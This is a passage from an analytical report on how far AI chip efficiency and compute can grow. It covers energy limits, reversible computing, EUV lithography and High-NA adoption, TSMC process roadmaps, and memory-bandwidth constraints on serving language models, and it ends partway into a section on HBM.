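Chip designers control only part of the remaining room for efficiency gains, because in the formula for wires, N depends mainly on design, while capacitance, length and voltage depend mainly on manufacturing. By a rough calculation, charging one wire takes 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, assuming today's capacitance, an average wire length of 240 nm and 0.7 volts. Rubin uses 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per 4-bit operation, as much as charging about 2,200 such wires. If designers cut that to 300, the middle of the range for N, efficiency would rise about sevenfold.

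The remaining factor of 33 would have to come from manufacturing, but the improvements in the industry's roadmap would cut energy use by a factor of only about 1.7. The roadmap projects a supply voltage of 0.6 volts, a 21% reduction in the spacing of transistor gates by 2037, and no fall in wire capacitance. This calculation is crude because it treats all of Rubin's energy, including its memory's, as if it went into short wires. Still, the size of the gap suggests that AI-driven chip design alone will not reach the ceiling. Reaching it would also take new materials and smaller transistors, which only process research can supply.

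### Forethought's two and six orders of magnitude

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the room within present chip technology at about two orders of magnitude, which is the 200-fold estimate rounded. It puts the total at about six if chips approach Landauer's limit:

1. One joule can erase 3 × 10²⁰ bits.
2. An operation on two 8-bit numbers returns one 8-bit number, so it loses 8 bits. Adding a little for intermediate steps gives about 10.
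3. The limit is therefore 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
4. Today's chips reach about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve about 3 million-fold, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The end point uses 8-bit numbers, but Forethought does not state the format of the starting point, 10¹³ operations per joule. It looks more like a 4-bit figure, because in early 2025 the B200 reached about 4 × 10¹² operations per joule at 8 bits and roughly twice that at 4 bits. Starting from the B200's 8-bit figure puts the end point 6.9 orders of magnitude away instead of 6.5. The mismatch made little difference, and it has since disappeared because Rubin reaches almost 10¹³ at 8 bits.

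The allowance of 10 erased bits matters much more. Conventional multipliers discard information at many gates, and each switch needs a safety margin above Landauer's limit. Even the most favourable transistor values in the 2023 estimate, assuming wires use no energy, give about 3 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations per joule, which is 4.4 orders of magnitude above 10¹³. Reaching six orders would require circuits that erase almost nothing in their intermediate steps and tolerate errors in individual bits. Six orders of magnitude is therefore a poor guide to what better versions of today's chips can achieve.

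### How long the room lasts

If efficiency grows by a constant factor g each year, the time to use up a reserve R is:

Years to the ceiling = ln R / ln g

| Reserve | 1.18-fold a year | 1.4-fold a year | 2-fold a year | 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 200-fold | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 1,000-fold | 42 | 21 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 million-fold | 90 | 44 | 22 | 11 |

Epoch AI's trend for leading chips at 16 bits is 1.4-fold a year, and Nvidia's rate from the A100 to the B300 is 1.18-fold. If a 200-fold improvement remains, achieving it would take about 16 years at 1.4-fold a year, 8 years at twofold and 4 years at fourfold. The 130-fold improvement left at 16 bits would take about a year less at the 1.4-fold and twofold rates.

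Faster design gets chips to the ceiling sooner without raising it. If operations per joule grew 1.4-fold a year from 2026, chips would use up the remaining 130-fold improvement in about 2041. If AI doubled the pace, they would reach the ceiling by about 2034. After that, installed compute could grow only as fast as the electricity supply, apart from gains in utilisation and shorter number formats.

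The uncertainty about the ceiling matters less than its size suggests. A 20-fold difference between the low and high estimates changes the date the ceiling is reached by 9 years at 1.4-fold annual growth, but by only 2 years at fourfold growth. A forecaster who expects very fast progress therefore gains little from a more precise estimate.

Growth in operations per joule will probably slow before it stops. Suppose efficiency can still rise 200-fold, and its growth rate falls in proportion to the number of doublings left. If growth starts at 1.4-fold a year, the first half of those doublings, a 14-fold gain, would take 11 years, compared with 8 years at a constant rate. Fourfold annual growth is also hard to reconcile with manufacturing times, because if a new generation of chips arrives each year, each one would have to be four times as efficient as the last.

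### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. Reversible computing avoids erasure by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. To save energy in practice, a chip also has to recover the energy stored in its capacitors instead of losing it as heat.

Engineers can reduce the energy lost as heat in charging a circuit by raising the supply voltage gradually. Charging a capacitor C through a resistance R from a fixed supply voltage V loses ½CV² as heat, however small R is. If the supply voltage rises steadily to V over a time t much longer than RC, the loss is only about (RC/t) × CV². When t is ten times RC, that is a fifth of the usual loss. Most of the charge flows back to the supply when the voltage falls. Circuits that work this way are called adiabatic, and their rising and falling supply voltage is called the power clock.

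Ice River, a test chip built by the British startup Vaire, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation in August 2025, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. The adder's factor fits the 30% figure if it is the ratio of a regular chip's energy use to Ice River's. A 1.41-fold gain equals about one year of normal progress.

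Ice River is still far from competing with AI chips. It uses a 22 nm process, several generations behind Rubin's, and runs at 500 megahertz, while the H100 runs at about 1,800. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company deliberately kept the logic simple and put more work into the resonator that recycles the energy. Vaire is aiming for competitive speed, power and area with its second chip. In *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, Peddie describes the early hardware as proof of concept. Vaire said in May 2025 that its technology could halve the electricity for many computations, but Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that nobody had independently verified the claim.

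Design studies give larger savings. In *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic*, Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) designed adiabatic gates for a 16 nm process. Single gates used up to 3.8 times less energy than conventional ones, and an adder used up to 5.3 times less than a conventional adder was estimated to use. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a circuit that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next.

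There are four main objections to these figures:

- Adiabatic circuits save energy by running slowly. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a method for converting ordinary circuits into adiabatic ones, warns that an energy figure means little without the speed at which the circuit achieved it.
- The power clock must itself be efficient, or it wastes the energy that the logic recovers. *RENESIS* leaves the clock's own losses out of its calculations.
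- Some losses stay the same however slowly the circuit runs, as *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) explains. They limit how much energy an adiabatic circuit can save.
- Most adiabatic designs carry each signal on a pair of wires, one of which charges in every cycle. A conventional wire may charge in only one cycle out of ten. An adiabatic circuit must then use less than a tenth of the energy per switch to come out ahead. Multiplying units in AI chips are busier than that, so for them the penalty is smaller.

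Vaire answers the objection about speed by pointing out that AI work runs in parallel. Halving the clock speed of an adiabatic chip cuts its power to a quarter, because it does half as many operations and each uses half the energy. Two half-speed chips can then do the work of one full-speed chip using half the electricity, as Earley explained to FirstPrinciples. The slower chips also run cooler, so they can sit closer together.

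Slow reversible chips make sense only if chips are cheap or electricity is very scarce. Ho and colleagues put an H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Buying two chips to halve the electricity bill would raise the total from $33,000 to $61,500 and require twice as much fab capacity. Slow reversible chips will make more sense if chips become much cheaper while electricity doesn't. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* argues that supercomputers will eventually need reversible computing because ordinary efficiency gains will run out.

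### Superconducting, analogue and optical computing

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance and can switch with very little energy, but most need temperatures of about 4 kelvin. At that temperature, Landauer's limit is 75 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator uses 74 joules to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin, so the total minimum energy is the same as at room temperature. Real refrigerators use several times more. Superconducting chips could still do more operations per joule than today's chips, which operate far above Landauer's limit, if their switches save more energy than the cooling uses.

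Analogue chips can use electrical laws to multiply. A memory cell stores a number as a conductance, and a voltage across the cell produces a current equal to the product of the two. Currents on a shared wire add up, which gives the sum of many products without moving the stored numbers. Noise limits the accuracy, and if most of it comes from random thermal motion, each extra bit of precision takes about four times as much energy. The chip also needs converters to turn the results back into digital numbers. The move to 4-bit arithmetic in AI makes the noise easier to tolerate, but it also reduces the energy digital chips use.

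Optical chips send signals as light, which does not have to charge a wire, so sending a signal farther takes little extra energy. However, light is hard to store, and most optical designs rely on electronics for memory and for some steps of the calculation. Every conversion between light and electricity takes energy. Light therefore has its clearest advantage over long distances, where one conversion at each end avoids charging a long wire.

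The chips compared with the ceiling are all conventional digital chips. An alternative would have to beat the conventional chips available when it reaches the market, not today's. If conventional chips improve 1.4-fold a year, a technology with a tenfold advantage today will have lost it after seven years of development. If they improve twofold a year, the advantage will last little more than three years. AI-driven design can make conventional chips improve faster, but it could also supply the design tools that reversible circuits still lack.

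## Judging how much finer chips can be printed

Most of the remaining potential gains in energy efficiency depend on smaller transistors and shorter wires. How small they can get depends first on lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto the wafer. The optics that ASML has built or proposed could in principle fit about five times as many features into the same area as its standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Chipmakers' announced processes use little of that potential. TSMC's next full generation, due in 2028, increases density by only about 20%.

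### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

1. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake.
3. A stronger pulse turns the pancake into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm.
4. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it into the printing part of the machine.
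5. More mirrors direct the light onto the mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The mask reflects the pattern, and further mirrors shrink it and project it onto the wafer.
6. The light changes a sensitive coating on the wafer, the resist. Chemicals wash away part of the coating, and etching then cuts the pattern into the material below.

The source repeats the first three steps 50,000 times a second, according to ASML. Meanwhile the wafer moves, so the machine prints one rectangle after another.

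The machine needs mirrors because almost everything, including air, absorbs EUV light, according to *What EUV lithography is* by TRUMPF, which makes the lasers. Tin debris would soon ruin the first mirror, so a flow of gas carries the debris away. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* reports that the mirror typically lasts well over a year.

### The resolution formula

The Rayleigh criterion gives the finest pattern that one exposure can print:

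Smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern. The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the resist, the angle of the light and the shapes on the mask.

The theoretical minimum of k₁ is 0.25, which follows from the way light bends:

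1. Lines a distance p apart split light into beams whose directions differ by an angle with sine wavelength/p. Finer lines spread the beams further apart.
2. The optics must collect at least two beams, because a single beam lights the wafer evenly and carries no pattern.
3. If the light strikes the mask at the best angle, the two beams can differ by at most 2 × NA.
4. The distance p must therefore be at least wavelength/(2 × NA), and the half-pitch at least 0.25 × wavelength/NA.

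Standard EUV machines have an NA of 0.33, and ASML's newer High-NA machines have an NA of 0.55. With 13.5 nm light, the theoretical limits are 0.25 × 13.5/0.33 = 10.2 nm and 0.25 × 13.5/0.55 = 6.1 nm. In practice, the machines reach about 13 and 8 nm in one exposure, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC prépare les photomasques de 12 pouces pour le High-NA EUV* (2026). Those practical figures imply a k₁ of about 0.32.

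Processor circuits have less regular patterns than memory and need a higher k₁. In slides from 2010, ASML's Benschop gave k₁ as 0.40 to 0.44 for logic and 0.27 to 0.30 for flash memory. The table shows half-pitches in nanometres and includes Hyper-NA, a machine that ASML has proposed but not built.

| Machine | NA | k₁ = 0.25 (limit) | k₁ = 0.32 (best in practice) | k₁ = 0.42 (logic, 2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
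| Standard EUV | 0.33 | 10.2 | 13.1 | 17.2 |
| High-NA | 0.55 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 10.3 |
| Hyper-NA | 0.75 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 7.6 |

At any fixed k₁, going from standard EUV to Hyper-NA makes lines 2.3 times finer, which allows about five times as many features per unit of area.

ASML's product page *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* advertises features 1.7 times smaller and transistor densities 2.9 times higher with High-NA. The density figure is the square of 1.7, so a chip would only become 2.9 times as dense if every part of it shrank equally in both directions. Both figures are also relative to a single exposure on a standard machine, but chipmakers already print finer lines by exposing the same layer several times.

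Most past gains in resolution came from shorter wavelengths. Resolution improved by about two orders of magnitude in 35 years, according to *The High NA EUV exposure tool* by van Schoot, Lok and colleagues. Going from 436 nm light to 13.5 nm improved it by a factor of 32, and the rest came from a larger aperture and a lower k₁. ASML's roadmap has no further cut in wavelength, so the remaining gains have to come from aperture and k₁.

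### Too few photons

Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that hits a small area varies at random. ASML rates its High-NA machines at a dose of 50 millijoules per square centimetre. A photon of 13.5 nm light carries about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so an average of about 34 photons land on each square nanometre, or about 2,200 on a square 8 nm wide.

Suppose the resist absorbs a fifth of the photons, about 435. The typical random variation is the square root of that number, about 21 photons, or 5%. Only about one square in ten million absorbs as little as three quarters of the average, but a chip with 100 billion squares would have about 10,000 like that, and some may end up as broken lines or short circuits.

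Finer printing makes this worse. A square 1.7 times narrower has about a third of the area, so it needs almost three times the dose to receive as many photons. A higher dose means a longer exposure, unless the source gets brighter. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt source that should eventually allow 400 to 500 wafers an hour, according to van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*. Chipmakers could use some of that extra light to raise the dose instead of printing more wafers.

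The resist also adds randomness, because its ingredients do not mix perfectly evenly and the electrons that a photon knocks loose travel a few nanometres before they react. A wider aperture keeps the image sharp over a smaller depth, so the resist has to be thinner. Kurt Ronse of the research institute imec expects Hyper-NA to worsen this problem and make etching harder, according to TweakTown's *ASML expects it will offer Hyper-NA chipmaking machines by 2030*.

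High-NA partly compensates with 40% more contrast between light and dark areas. Higher contrast makes edges sharper, so they move less when the number of photons varies, and ASML says chipmakers can therefore use a lower dose.

### The cost of printing a layer several times

Chipmakers can print finer features than a single exposure allows by dividing one layer's pattern among two or three masks, but each extra exposure needs its own mask, etching and alignment. Intel found that High-NA could replace three exposures with one, according to Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*. ASML's Storms (2025) puts the saving at 20 to 35% of the cost of patterning the most demanding layers.

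The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* reports that a High-NA machine costs about $400 million, twice as much as a standard one. Whether it saves money depends on how many exposures it replaces. ASML's current standard machine handles 230 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The next High-NA model should handle 190, or 160 if it has to join two exposures into one pattern, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

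| Exposures on the standard machine | Finished wafers per hour, standard | High-NA output relative to standard | The same with joined exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 115 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 77 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

A High-NA machine costs twice as much as a standard EUV machine, so on machine cost alone it pays for itself only on layers that would otherwise need three exposures. Savings on masks and etching make it somewhat easier to break even. This explains why TSMC, which makes most AI chips, spent years questioning the price.

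### The largest chip one exposure can print

A standard EUV machine exposes a rectangle of at most 26 × 33 mm, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*. That is 858 mm², and Nvidia's H100 fills 95% of it. An AI chip made from a single die can hardly get any larger, which is why Blackwell uses two.

High-NA machines halve the rectangle that is exposed at once. A standard machine shrinks the mask's pattern, which is 132 mm long, fourfold in both directions. If a High-NA machine did the same, its wider cone of light would make incoming and reflected light overlap at the mask, so its mirrors shrink the pattern eightfold along its length. The same mask then prints a rectangle only 132/8 = 16.5 mm long, as SemiWiki describes, and the exposed area falls to 429 mm².

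According to ASML (2026), designers of large AI chips using today's masks can either arrange the chip to fit within the smaller rectangle or stitch two exposures together along a seam. Fitting the chip to the rectangle is ordinary design work, which AI can help with. Stitching also needs very precise alignment, and it slows the machine by about 16%.

Larger masks would remove the seam. In a joint announcement with ASML, TSMC (2026) aimed for a pilot line for 12-inch masks by 2031 and production-ready machines by 2033. Mask makers would need new equipment and chip factories would need new handling systems, so faster chip design would not bring those dates forward.

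Meanwhile, companies are putting more dies into each package. TSMC now makes packages the size of 5.5 full exposures and plans one the size of 14 for 2028, with about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to TSMC (2026). A package the size of 40 exposures should follow in 2029, though TSMC (2025) had scheduled it for 2027. Larger packages speed up communication between dies, but they do not increase the number of processors each wafer yields.

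### On-chip memory that barely shrinks

Processors keep the data they need most in static random-access memory (SRAM), which sits on the same die as the arithmetic circuits. An SRAM cell stores one bit with six transistors. Engineers already pack these transistors about as tightly as the manufacturing rules allow, and smaller transistors differ more from one another, which makes the cell unreliable. SRAM has therefore almost stopped shrinking. TSMC's upcoming A16 process improves its density by at most 8 to 10%, according to Wccftech's *TSMC A16 node promises speed boost, power cut over 2nm*.

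The effect on a whole chip depends on how much of it is memory. TSMC's density figures assume a chip with 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, according to AnandTech's *TSMC's Roadmap at a Glance*. If logic became twice as dense while the other parts stayed the same size, the chip's area would fall from 1 to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so overall density would rise by a third. Even if logic took up no space, density would only double.

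Each AI chip has its own mix, so the figure will vary. Designers can also move some SRAM onto a separate die made with an older, cheaper process, or use less SRAM and rely more on off-die memory.

### What each new process adds

TSMC states how each process compares with an earlier one. N3E is one of its 3 nm processes, N2 is its first 2 nm process, and N2P is an improved N2. Newer names use ångströms, so A14 stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm. The table combines TSMC's announcements with the figures AnandTech collected for N2.

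| Process | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 1.15-fold | Late 2025 |
| A16 | N2P | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | 1.07- to 1.10-fold | 2027 |
| A14 | N2 | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | About 1.2-fold | 2028 |
| N2U | N2P | 3–4% higher | 8–10% lower | 1.02- to 1.03-fold (logic) | 2028 |
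| A13 | A14 | Higher, no figure | Lower, no figure | 1.06-fold | 2029 |

A customer can get the full speed gain or the full power reduction, but not both. People often overestimate a new process by adding the two columns together.

A die of fixed size holds about 1.2 times as many transistors on A14 as on N2, and they run 1.10 to 1.15 times as fast, so performance rises 1.32- to 1.38-fold and power about 1.2-fold. The two processes are roughly three years apart, so the performance gain is 10 to 11% a year, compared with 33% a year for performance per unit of area from Nvidia's A100 to its B300. If the customer takes the power saving instead of the extra speed, operations per joule rise 1.33- to 1.43-fold, or 10 to 13% a year, well below Epoch AI's 40% annual trend for the leading chips.

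To keep chips improving 1.35-fold a year, designers would have to contribute about a 1.2-fold improvement every year on top of the gains from manufacturing. AMD's best result with AI help is smaller, at 14% on selected circuits. TSMC's figures are targets for a mixed chip, and a chip made up mostly of arithmetic circuits could do somewhat better.

### When chipmakers plan to use High-NA

| Company | Product | Date |
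|---|---|---|
| Intel | Some layers of 18A processors | Already in production |
| Intel | 14A logic | Trial production in 2028, volume in 2029 |
| Samsung | Memory (DRAM) | By 2028 |
| SK Hynix | Memory | From 2028 |
| Samsung | 1 nm logic | Around 2030 |
| TSMC | Advanced logic | From 2030 |

Intel was the first company to sell chips with layers printed on High-NA machines. It uses the machines for some laptop processors, and the share of working chips matches that from the standard machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel has run more than a million wafers through High-NA machines, including wafers for testing and research.

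Sources disagree about when Intel will start production on 14A, its next process and the first it designed around High-NA. Tom's Hardware gives 2028. Futurum Group's *Will Intel Foundry’s High-NA EUV Lead Compound Into a 14A Advantage?* puts trial production in 2028 and volume production in 2029, so the earlier date may refer to the trial stage. Intel has said it will build 14A factories only if outside customers commit to using them. According to Bits&Chips' *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*, Intel has also offered a version of 14A that needs only standard EUV, with no change to the chip's design.

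Memory makers can move sooner because their chips are smaller and fit within the halved rectangle. ASML (2026) confirms Samsung's 2028 date for memory but gives none for logic. The date of around 2030 for Samsung's 1 nm logic comes from press reports that TrendForce (2026) summarises.

The date when TSMC adopts High-NA matters most for AI. Tom's Hardware puts it at 2030 to 2031, while TSMC says volume production with High-NA will start in 2030. TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reports that the processes TSMC plans for 2029 do not use High-NA. Few AI processors will therefore benefit before about 2031. Dating High-NA's effect on AI compute from Intel's first products would put it several years too early.

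### What AI and faster computing do for masks

Light bends as it passes the features on a mask, so the pattern on the wafer never quite matches the mask. For decades engineers have corrected this by adding small extra shapes to the mask. A newer method, inverse lithography, starts from the pattern the engineers want on the wafer and calculates backwards:

1. Software simulates what a trial mask would print.
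2. It measures the difference between that result and the intended circuit.
3. It changes the mask to reduce the difference and simulates again.

The resulting masks print more accurately but take about ten times as long to calculate as the older corrections, according to the 2023 Bloomberg Opinion column *AI Is Helping Create the Chips That Design AI Chips*. Nvidia's cuLitho software moves the calculation from ordinary processors to GPUs. Nvidia claimed a tenfold speed-up in 2022 and a 40-fold one in 2023, when it was working on the software with TSMC and Synopsys. At 40-fold, inverse lithography takes a quarter of the time that the older corrections took on ordinary processors, so a factory can use it on more layers.

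Most of that speed-up comes from faster computing rather than AI. The speed-up also shortens only one step. If calculating a mask takes two weeks, a 40-fold speed-up cuts the wait to about eight hours. That saves less than 4% of the 13 months between Jalapeño's tape-out and its planned first deployment.

Better masks improve resolution only by lowering k₁. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes a related method that shapes the light before it reaches the mask. If the two together lowered k₁ from 0.32 to 0.25, a standard machine's half-pitch would fall from 13.1 to 10.2 nm, enough for about 1.6 times as many features per unit of area. Better calculation could not repeat that gain, because the tin plasma would still emit light at 13.5 nm and the mirrors would still collect the same cone of light. Once lines are too close together, the optics catch only one beam, and the wafer receives uniform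 light whatever the mask looks like.

AI is also used to find defects. The Bloomberg column notes that software has taken over the visual inspection of chips from people. This can raise the share of working chips without printing finer features.

### Other ways to fit more into a chip

**Stacked transistors.** Logic uses two complementary kinds of transistor, which today sit side by side. Building one on top of the other could cut the area of a logic cell by up to about half, and would also shrink SRAM cells. The obstacle is process research into how to make the upper transistor without overheating the lower one, and how to connect wires to the lower one through very narrow gaps. Lithography would still limit stacked designs, since TSMC expects more complex transistors to need more High-NA layers.

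**Power from the back of the wafer.** Power and signal wires have traditionally shared the space above the transistors. TSMC's A16 moves the power wires underneath, which leaves more room for signals and loses less voltage on the way. Most of A16's gains over N2P come from this change. The factory must thin the wafer and connect the wires from behind. Volume production has slipped from 2026 to 2027. For customers, the remaining obstacle is mainly design, because Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update* notes that the new layout solves some problems and creates others. AI-driven chip design could shorten the design work.

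**Chip stacking.** TSMC plans to bond one A14 die on top of another from 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as in stacks of N2 dies. TSMC has largely solved the manufacturing problem of bonding, so the harder part is again design. Engineers have to divide the circuit between the dies and get the heat out of the lower one. Stacking raises performance per package, but it uses the wafer area of both dies, so it raises performance per wafer only if the shorter wires save enough energy or time.

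**Hyper-NA** lithography would raise the aperture from 0.55 to 0.75, which divides the half-pitch by 1.36 if k₁ stays the same. Features would then be 27% smaller, or about 5.8 nm, rather than about 36% smaller and near 5 nm, as Futurum Group reports. Reaching 5 nm would also require lowering k₁ to 0.28. Development is not certain. *ASML teases detail of hyper-NA EUV optics* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that ASML's chief executive has told investors the company would go ahead when customers needed the machine and the business case made sense. The obstacles are mirrors, resists and cost, none of which depends on chip design.

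**Rival light sources.** Nikon, Canon and several Chinese companies make machines that use deep ultraviolet light, an older technology. Its shortest wavelength in common use is 193 nm, so these machines need many more exposures than 13.5 nm machines to print the same pattern. A particle accelerator could replace the tin droplets as the source of 13.5 nm light, but TRUMPF, which would lose laser business to it, says it would have to be the size of a football pitch. If an accelerator produced more of this light, machines could print wafers faster, but the lines would be no finer.

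Finer lines would need a shorter wavelength. At 6.75 nm, half of today's, a machine with an NA of 0.55 and a k₁ of 0.32 could print a half-pitch of 3.9 nm. But each photon would carry twice the energy, so the same dose would contain half as many photons and vary more at random. Today's mirrors also reflect only a narrow band around 13.5 nm. According to ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA*, a new wavelength requires new machines, light sources, optical materials, resists and processes. AI would therefore take longest to speed up this route, because researchers would have to develop all of these together and test them on real wafers.

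## Checking memory bandwidth and memory supply

Printing smaller features fits more arithmetic circuits on a chip, but those circuits are useful only if data reaches them fast enough. AI chips keep most of that data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor. Compute growth is therefore limited by how fast a chip can read from its HBM and by how much HBM memory makers can produce each year. Chip designers can do a good deal to raise the reading speed but much less to increase the supply.

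### Why a processor waits for data

A language model has billions of parameters, which are numbers set during training. To produce each token, the chip must do arithmetic with most or all of them. They don't fit in the processor's own memory, so the chip reads them again from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for every token. It can't work on several tokens of one answer together, because each token depends on the one before.

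When a chip processes a prompt, unlike when it writes an answer, it has all the tokens from the start, so it can read each parameter once and use it for every token. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) concludes that arithmetic often limits how fast a chip processes prompts, while memory limits how fast it writes answers. Training resembles prompt processing.

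Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs per byte it loads from memory, in the definition that Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, use. It determines how fast a chip can run:

1. A task needs F operations and moves B bytes, so its intensity is I = F/B.
2. At a peak speed of P operations per second, the arithmetic takes at least F/P seconds.
3. At a bandwidth of W bytes per second, moving the data takes at least B/W seconds.
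4. The chip can calculate and load data at the same time, so the task takes at least the longer of the two times.
5. Dividing F by that time gives the speed.

Attainable speed = the smaller of P and W × I

Nvidia specifies a dense 4-bit peak of 35 petaFLOP per second for its Rubin chip, with 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. Dividing the peak by the bandwidth gives about 1,820 operations per byte. Workloads that perform fewer operations per byte moved to or from HBM leave some of Rubin's arithmetic circuits idle.

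### One user and many users on a Rubin chip

Suppose a Rubin chip runs a model with 200 billion 4-bit parameters, which take up 100 GB. For each token, the chip uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per half byte, or four per byte. With one user, the attainable speed is 19.2 × 10¹² bytes per second × 4 operations per byte, or about 77 teraFLOP per second, which is 0.2% of the peak.

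A chip that serves several users at once can read each parameter once and apply it to everyone's next token. If parameters were the only data the chip had to read, 456 users would be enough to reach the peak. But the chip must also read each conversation's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens. The table uses an assumed cache size of 1 GB per user and leaves out the arithmetic on the caches.

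| Users | Data read per step (GB) | Operations per byte | Share of peak | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 4 | 0.2% | 190 | 190 |
| 10 | 110 | 36 | 2% | 175 | 1,750 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 11% | 96 | 9,600 |
| 188 | 288 | 261 | 14% | 67 | 12,500 |

The memory is full at 188 users. More memory would make room for more users, but the chip could never exceed 22% of its peak, because each extra user adds 1 GB of memory reads and only 400 billion operations.

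In the table, doubling Rubin's peak speed would only halve the share of peak, while doubling its bandwidth would double the tokens per second in every row. When the chip reads a 1,000-token prompt, however, the intensity is close to 4,000 and arithmetic sets the limit. A design with faster arithmetic therefore speeds up training and prompt reading but may not speed up text generation.

Many recent models are harder to serve than this one because they use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only a few of many separate blocks of parameters. If each token uses one block in 32, the chip must serve 32 times as many users for each block to process the same number of tokens every time it is read from memory.

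Gholami and colleagues saw the effect in a test on an Intel processor. GPT-2, an early language model, took much longer than BERT-Base, although the two are similar in size and needed about the same number of operations. GPT-2 generates one token at a time, while BERT-Base processes all its tokens together. The test served one user at a time, which is the worst case for memory.

### How far compute and bandwidth have diverged

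Gholami and colleagues report that, over 20 years, every two years brought a 3-fold increase in the peak speed of server chips, a 1.6-fold increase in memory bandwidth, and a 1.4-fold increase in the bandwidth of links between chips. Over the whole period, peak speed rose about 60,000-fold and memory bandwidth about 100-fold.

The gap widens more slowly if the number format stays fixed. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The ratio of speed to bandwidth therefore grew 17% a year, compared with 37% a year in the longer series.

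HBM4, which reached the market in 2026, narrows the gap further. It has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as earlier generations. Ma and Patterson list a maximum of 819 GB per second for a stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, and 2,048 GB per second for a stack of HBM4. Each of Rubin's eight stacks runs at 2,400 GB per second.

| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
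| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | At most 4.1 | 19.2 | At least 4.7-fold |
| 16-bit peak (petaFLOP per second) | 0.99 | 4 | 4-fold |
| 8-bit peak (petaFLOP per second) | 1.98 | 17.5 | 8.8-fold |

Memory bandwidth has kept up with 16-bit arithmetic since 2022. It has fallen behind arithmetic in shorter formats only because Nvidia devoted so much of the new chip to them. Part of the bandwidth gain came from using eight memory stacks instead of five, so each processor needs more memory.

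Customers do not always get the bandwidth a chipmaker announces. In January 2026, Nvidia promised 22 TB per second for Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. The current specification is 13% lower.

### The energy cost of reading memory

Reading a bit from memory outside the processor takes about 5 picojoules (1 pJ is 10⁻¹² joules), according to figures that Ho and colleagues collected. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes 80 pJ, as much energy as about 530 operations on such numbers at 0.15 pJ each.

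Memory has become more efficient. Slides by Horowitz give 30 pJ per bit for older chips, while Ma and Patterson estimate that an HBM4 stack draws 40 watts at 1,638 GB per second, or about 3 pJ per bit. At that rate, Rubin's memory would draw about 470 watts at full bandwidth, around a quarter of the 1,800 watts Nvidia assumes for the whole chip.

For a single user, fetching a 4-bit parameter takes 12 pJ and allows two operations, so memory access alone uses 6 pJ per operation. That is about 120 times the energy Rubin uses per 4-bit operation at its peak.

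Ho and colleagues' estimated ceiling on energy efficiency leaves out the energy used to read memory. With 1 GB caches, the example above can't exceed 400 operations per byte read. If each bit takes 3 pJ to read, efficiency would stay below 1.6 × 10¹³ operations per joule even if the arithmetic took no energy. The estimated ceiling for 4-bit arithmetic is almost 300 times higher. Better arithmetic circuits wouldn't bring text generation close to that ceiling unless memory reads also used less energy or became less frequent.

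### Why HBM takes so much silicon

HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. Making it takes several extra steps:

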